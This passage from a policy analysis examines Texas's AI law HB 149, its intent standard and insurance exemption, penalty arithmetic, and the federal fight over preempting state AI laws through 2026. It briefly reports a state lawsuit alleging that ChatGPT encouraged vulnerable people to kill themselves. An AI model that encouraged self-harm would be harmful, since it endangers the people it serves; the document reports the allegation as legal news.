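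Suppose the errors fell mostly on Black homeowners because of poor data, and nobody intended this. HB 1709 defined algorithmic discrimination by what a system "creates" when deployed, as LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB1709 Compare Versions* (2025) shows. The insurer could have been liable if it had not taken reasonable care and other state or federal law made the disparity illegal. Under HB 149, the disparity alone would not be enough, and the state would have to prove intent.

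Even an insurer that deliberately used the tool to refuse Black homeowners would probably not violate HB 149's discrimination ban. The ban does not apply to insurance services if the insurer is subject to the state's insurance laws on unfair discrimination or unfair practices, as Texas insurers ordinarily are. The exemption also covers the developer of the tool. The homeowners would have to rely on those insurance laws and on federal civil rights law. Capriglione's example therefore doesn't work under the act. The exemption was missing from the bill he filed but was in the text the House passed in April, two months before Abbott signed the law.

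The possible totals show how much depends on the exemption and on how a court counts violations:

| Law and type of violation | Penalty for each refusal | Total for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| HB 1709, not cured | $50,000–$100,000 | $250 million–$500 million |
| HB 149, curable but not cured | $10,000–$12,000 | $50 million–$60 million |
| HB 149, uncurable | $80,000–$200,000 | $400 million–$1 billion |

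An ordinary insurer would owe nothing under HB 149. The act's penalties for discrimination would apply only to a company outside the exemption that had intended to discriminate. Even then, a court might not count each refusal as a separate violation. The act bans developing or deploying a system with unlawful intent, so the company could argue that it had deployed one system and committed one violation. The most it could owe for that is $200,000 plus any daily penalties.

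### What survived from the 2024 recommendations

HB 149 kept most of Whiting and Dunmoyer's recommendations on enforcement: the attorney general as the main enforcer, no private lawsuits, a chance to cure violations, and large fines. It also partly adopted their idea of rewarding companies that follow outside standards. A company that substantially complies with the NIST risk framework has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review.

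HB 149 leaves out most of the duties they had proposed for private companies, including nearly everything in their chapter on high-risk systems. It doesn't require impact assessments or third-party audits, create a general right of appeal, set minimum safeguards for general-purpose models, or ban emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. It defines developers and deployers separately, a distinction they had called critical, but places the same prohibitions on both.

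Dunmoyer has not publicly explained why he supported a bill so much narrower than the one he had helped design on paper, so any account of his reasons is a guess. In the press release he called the bill "the culmination of years of work" by Capriglione and hundreds of stakeholders, without mentioning what Capriglione had taken out. His remark that the bill gave the industry what it had asked for suggests he accepted some of the objections to HB 1709. He may also have preferred a modest law in 2025 to waiting two more years for a stronger one, which would fit his argument for acting early.

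### The law since January 2026

The attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to put the complaint system online. *Texas TRAIGA Compliance Requirements*, a guide from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the system was already running and that the state had not publicly filed any enforcement action by mid-2026. There are no known court challenges to the act and no known participants in the sandbox.

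No appointments to the HB 149 council are known either. In November 2025 Abbott appointed eight people to a similarly named board, but that board deals with government systems (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board*, 2025).

The state's biggest AI case so far relies on an older law. On 23 October 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that Paxton sued under the state's deceptive trade practices laws and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. OpenAI said it continually improves ChatGPT's safeguards and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

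HB 149 bans AI that encourages suicide, but to sue under it Paxton would have had to show that OpenAI intended this and give the company 60 days to fix the problem. He avoided both requirements by suing under the older law. His choice supports the free-market groups' claim that existing law already covered AI. It also fits what Whiting and Dunmoyer wanted, which was for the state to enforce AI rules through its deceptive trade practices law. But it weakens Dunmoyer's claim about clear rules, because a company can comply with HB 149 and still face a large state lawsuit over the same product. Paxton is also asking for a court-appointed evaluator to approve OpenAI's new models, which resembles the pre-release approval that TPPF opposed in California.

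The case also bears on Welch's complaint about the single enforcer. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, whose Grok competes with ChatGPT, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. She also notes that Texas had taken no action over sexual deepfakes that users made with Grok. This doesn't show that the donations influenced Paxton, and HB 149's "sole intent" test would make a deepfake case against Grok very difficult. But if an attorney general declines to act, nobody else can bring a case under the law.

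That power will soon pass to Nathan Johnson, a Democrat who won the race for attorney general in November, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that Johnson and the incoming governor have promised more regulation of industry and more consumer protection. Dunmoyer has made no known public comment on the OpenAI suit, the election or how the state has applied HB 149.

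## Whether Congress should override state AI laws

Congress could stop Texas from enforcing HB 149. In May 2025, while the bill was still before the Texas Senate, the US House voted to bar states from enforcing nearly all AI laws for ten years. In an unsigned paper that month, TPPF asked Congress to spare Texas but still restrain states like California. Dunmoyer's only known comments on federal preemption in his own name are the passages he wrote with Whiting in 2024.

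### The moratorium and its defeat

House Republicans put the moratorium into a large budget bill, which the House passed 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the moratorium, reprints the full text in its *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). Under the moratorium, no state or city could enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

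The text exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty. It also exempted laws meant mainly to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up permits, as long as they added no requirements on design, data, documentation or civil liability. Such a requirement was allowed if federal law also imposed it, or if a general law imposed it equally on comparable non-AI systems.

In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) treated these conditions as separate exceptions, so that a state could still apply its ordinary consumer protection law to AI. But the moratorium's text joins the conditions with "and". Under a literal reading, a general law would have qualified for an exception only if its main purpose was also to help AI. Courts could have avoided this odd result by deciding that a general law does not regulate AI.

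HB 149's bans would not have qualified under either reading, because they apply only to AI and carry civil penalties. Treon reported in *Federal Budget Bill Threatens Texas AI Regulation Framework* that the moratorium would make the Texas act impossible to enforce. The sandbox might have survived, because it removes legal obstacles. Texas could also have kept prosecuting people under its criminal laws on child sexual abuse material. If Frazier and Thierer were right about general laws, the state's 2026 suit against OpenAI could also have proceeded, because it relies on the deceptive trade practices law.

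It was less clear whether the moratorium would override state privacy laws. A Minnesota legislator told the IAPP that it would probably override the profiling provisions of his state's privacy act, even though those provisions never mention AI. A former Oklahoma legislator disagreed. The same question could have arisen about HB 4, the Texas privacy law that Dunmoyer had supported.

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions that are not mainly about the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. A state could share in a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it stopped regulating AI for ten years. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* reported that HB 149, which Abbott had just signed,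 would probably put Texas's share at risk. Texas could have kept enforcing the law by giving up the money, but senators disagreed about how much was at stake. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a loophole endangered all $42 billion of the federal broadband programme.

Cruz then agreed to a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI rules and disliked putting internet grants at risk. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin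 suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed, and he continued to promote preemption afterward.

### TPPF's argument for a narrower moratorium

TPPF published its paper under the name of Better Tech for Tomorrow, the campaign that Dunmoyer was then directing. He may well have written or approved it, but no known source connects him to the text. The argument of the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *State AI policy preemption* has five steps:

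1. States like California and Colorado are burying the industry in red tape, which gives an advantage to adversaries such as China.
2. Texas's two AI bills, HB 149 and SB 1964, ban specific abuses instead of requiring tests or licences before release, and lawmakers spent years preparing them with industry.
3. This approach fits President Trump and Vice President Vance's aims for AI, and other states can copy it while there is no comprehensive national framework.
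4. The moratorium as written would block Texas's laws along with California's.
5. Congress should therefore adopt a "more tailored approach" that stops heavy-handed states and preserves the work of states trying to follow the administration.

The fourth step is correct. The first is the weakest, because the paper's main example is California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed eight months earlier. Colorado had passed its law, but TPPF doesn't describe any of the law's requirements. It also doesn't estimate what either state's rules would cost or explain how China would gain.

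TPPF also weakens its own case for federal action. It says that driving companies out of California is "a feature, not a bug" and that Texas welcomes them. If companies could escape California's rules by moving to Texas, those rules would do little damage to the country. A better argument for preemption is that companies can't escape by moving, because a state can regulate anyone who sells there. *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress from Americans for Prosperity, later made this point by warning that a few states could set national standards. But the same reasoning applies to Texas, which also has a large market and wanted its law to be a national model.

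The paper's description of the Texas bills is only partly accurate. TPPF says they prohibit an AI system developed with the "sole intent" to create child sexual abuse material, social scoring, surveillance and other violations of civil liberties. In the version of HB 149 that Abbott signed, only the bans on illegal sexual images and on infringing constitutional rights use that demanding test. Former Texas legislator Frank Corte was more careful in a 2026 defence of the act, *AI Guardrails Can Be Pro-Innovation*, which mentions "sole intention" only for constitutional rights.

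The error makes the law sound more lenient towards companies than it is, which suited a paper meant to reassure Congress. TPPF also calls the bills "outcomes-based" just before describing a test of intent. Dunmoyer likewise confused outcomes with intent in his remarks to the Tribune that month. The main comparison is still correct, since HB 149 requires no tests or licences before release.

### Whether one rule could spare Texas and stop California

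TPPF proposed no wording for its tailored moratorium. The only test it offered was whether a state was "attempting to align" with Trump and Vance's agenda. Congress could hardly write that into a ten-year law, since the agenda would change with the president. A later administration could use the same test to protect California's laws and block Texas's.

Congress could instead set a rule about the kind of law a state may pass, whichever state passes it. The choice of rule would greatly affect who benefits:

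| Rule | HB 149 | SB 1047, if enacted | Colorado's 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| States may apply general laws but not AI-specific ones | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| States may regulate the use of AI but not model development | Mostly spared | Mostly blocked | Mostly spared |
| States may ban deliberate abuses but not require tests or assessments in advance | Mostly spared | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked |
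| States may regulate only child safety and government use | Partly spared | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked |

The rule about deliberate abuses comes closest to what TPPF wanted. It would be neutral in that California could pass a law like HB 149 and keep it. It would still favour Texas's policy over Colorado's, but any preemption law has to favour some policies, and Congress is entitled to choose between them. TPPF would then have to show that punishing deliberate abuse works better than requiring companies to look for harm beforehand, which its paper mostly assumes.

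A moratorium drawn to protect HB 149 would also have stopped a later Texas legislature from adopting much of TPPF's own advice, including the impact assessments and audits that Whiting and Dunmoyer had recommended.

### City rules and the patchwork of state laws

In the 2024 report, Whiting and Dunmoyer wanted the state to override local AI rules. Their main example was New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish information about it. They cited a study of 391 employers that found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. This shows that the law worked badly. But a state law with the same loose definitions and small fines might have done no better, so the study doesn't show that a city was the wrong government to pass it.

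Whiting and Dunmoyer also expected companies to argue that states should stay out of AI to avoid a patchwork of laws. The two agreed that uniform rules were preferable but called the argument "unpersuasive" because Congress had failed to act on privacy, children's online safety and AI. If Texas passed a strong law, they wrote, other states could copy it and produce the uniformity that companies wanted.

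A state can consistently override its cities and resist Congress, because states have their own constitutional powers and cities get theirs from the state. A practical difference fits Whiting and Dunmoyer's reasoning better. They wanted Texas to replace local rules with a comprehensive state law, whereas the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal law. Capriglione objected on similar grounds, telling the IAPP that Congress was "still quite a ways away" from a law that would protect his constituents.

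This defence would fail if Congress passed a comprehensive AI law, because Whiting and Dunmoyer complained that Congress had done nothing and gave no reason why states should keep separate rules after it acted. If they disliked such a law, they would have to object to its requirements rather than to preemption itself.

Another problem with their prediction about copying is that states can copy California or Colorado as easily as Texas. Legislators in several states had already introduced bills like Colorado's. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that by June 2026 states had stepped back from broad bills and were passing narrower ones on children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes. This looks more like Texas's approach than Colorado's, but the new laws deal with subjects that HB 149 barely covers, so states were not converging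 on the Texas text.

In its May 2025 paper, TPPF also put much less trust in states copying one another than it had in its 2024 report. It still called Texas a model for other states, but it now wanted Congress to stop some of them from choosing a different one. The change shows that TPPF cared more about what the rules required than about whether they were uniform. It would have disliked all fifty states adopting SB 1047 even more than it disliked differing state laws, although companies would then have had a single standard.

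### Between R Street and Angela Paxton

TPPF's position was stricter on other states than many Texas Republicans wanted, but more protective of state law than its usual free-market allies wanted. Thierer of R Street had welcomed HB 149 but supported limits that would have blocked it. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025 and argued that even two states' separate reporting and audit rules could burden small developers. They thought states should write technology-neutral laws, such as stronger discrimination law for all automated lending decisions, not only those that use AI.

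That approach has a clear advantage over TPPF's because it doesn't require Congress to judge which states have good AI policies, and it leaves people some protection under existing law. Its weakness is that some problems are specific to AI. HB 149 bans sexual text chats in which a system imitates a child, and a legislature would struggle to write a sensible version of that rule without mentioning AI.

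Cruz made a broader case for preemption based on economic growth and competition with China. Treon reported that Cruz compared the moratorium to the "10-year Internet tax moratorium" of 1998, which Cruz credited with helping online commerce. The original tax moratorium lasted only three years, though Congress kept extending it. It also restricted only certain taxes and let states apply their consumer protection laws to online shops, so it is a weak precedent for blocking rules about harm.

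State senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, opposed the moratorium outright and called it "federal overreach". She told The Texas Tribune that it would leave Texas unable to protect children from AI-generated pornography. This overstated the effect of the Senate version, which would have let Texas enforce its laws if it gave up the money. In November 2025 she and 15 other state senators, eight of them Republicans, asked Cruz and Senator John Cornyn to oppose any federal attempt to restrict state AI laws. Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump's order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that Paxton wanted a national framework eventually but thought states should be free to act in the meantime.

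Paxton's position protects HB 149 more reliably than TPPF's, because it doesn't depend on Congress approving of the law. But it also leaves California and Colorado free to regulate AI, which TPPF was unwilling to accept. TPPF's closest ally was probably Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. In June 2025 he rejected a blanket ban but wanted "narrow, targeted limits" on bills modelled on California's and Colorado's.

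Other conservative groups in the states moved closer to R Street's position. Texas Policy Research, a smaller Austin organisation, welcomed a federal pause in *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws*. In its January 2026 letter, Americans for Prosperity asked Congress to temporarily preempt "certain" state AI laws. More than 40 organisations signed, including R Street and state think tanks in Arizona, Michigan and Florida. TPPF did not sign, though in May it had also asked for limits on only some state laws.

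### Federal action since the moratorium

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025. Congress considered adding it to the annual defence bill, and a draft executive order began to circulate. According to HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025), attorneys general from 36 states wrote to congressional leaders to oppose preemption. Congress left it out of the defence bill, but Trump signed the order on 11 December, with Cruz beside him.

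The order threatens to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Texas stood to receive up to $3.3 billion, according to Route Fifty. The order also gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of such laws, as Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* explains. Carol Alvarado, the Democratic leader in the Texas Senate, argued that only Congress could override state law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but federal agencies can sometimes override state laws using powers Congress has given them.

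TPPF had assumed that the White House would see Texas as an ally, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025) listed the Texas act with Colorado's and California's as a likely target. The firm thought the order was aimed at discrimination and disclosure rules, though, and HB 149 puts few of those on private companies. There is no known federal challenge to the act.

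On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation. Under it, Congress would override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but states would keep their general laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmakers Respond to Trump's Proposed National AI Framework*. The framework would allow HB 149's limits on government. The bans that HB 149 places on private companies would survive only if Congress decided that they were not an undue burden. TPPF had asked Congress to make a similar judgement. The two Texas legislators quoted in the article were more worried about data centres using up rural water and power.

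A House draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan followed in June. For three years, it would override state laws on developing AI models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported that states could not require testing before a model's release but could still regulate how people use AI. For Texas, this would be much milder than the moratorium. HB 149 bans both developing and deploying AI systems for certain purposes, so the state might lose some of its power over developers but could still act against companies that deploy such systems.

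In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also override state AI laws. The draft would be an awkward compromise for TPPF because it offers the national framework that was missing in 2025 but includes the kind of pre-release control that TPPF opposed in California. It also addresses the danger from advanced AI that Whiting and Dunmoyer described in 2024, which HB 149 does not cover.

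Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' midterm gains to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, but thinks those gains could lead to a federal standard. Neither Dunmoyer nor TPPF has made any known statement on the executive order, the White House framework or the bills in Congress.
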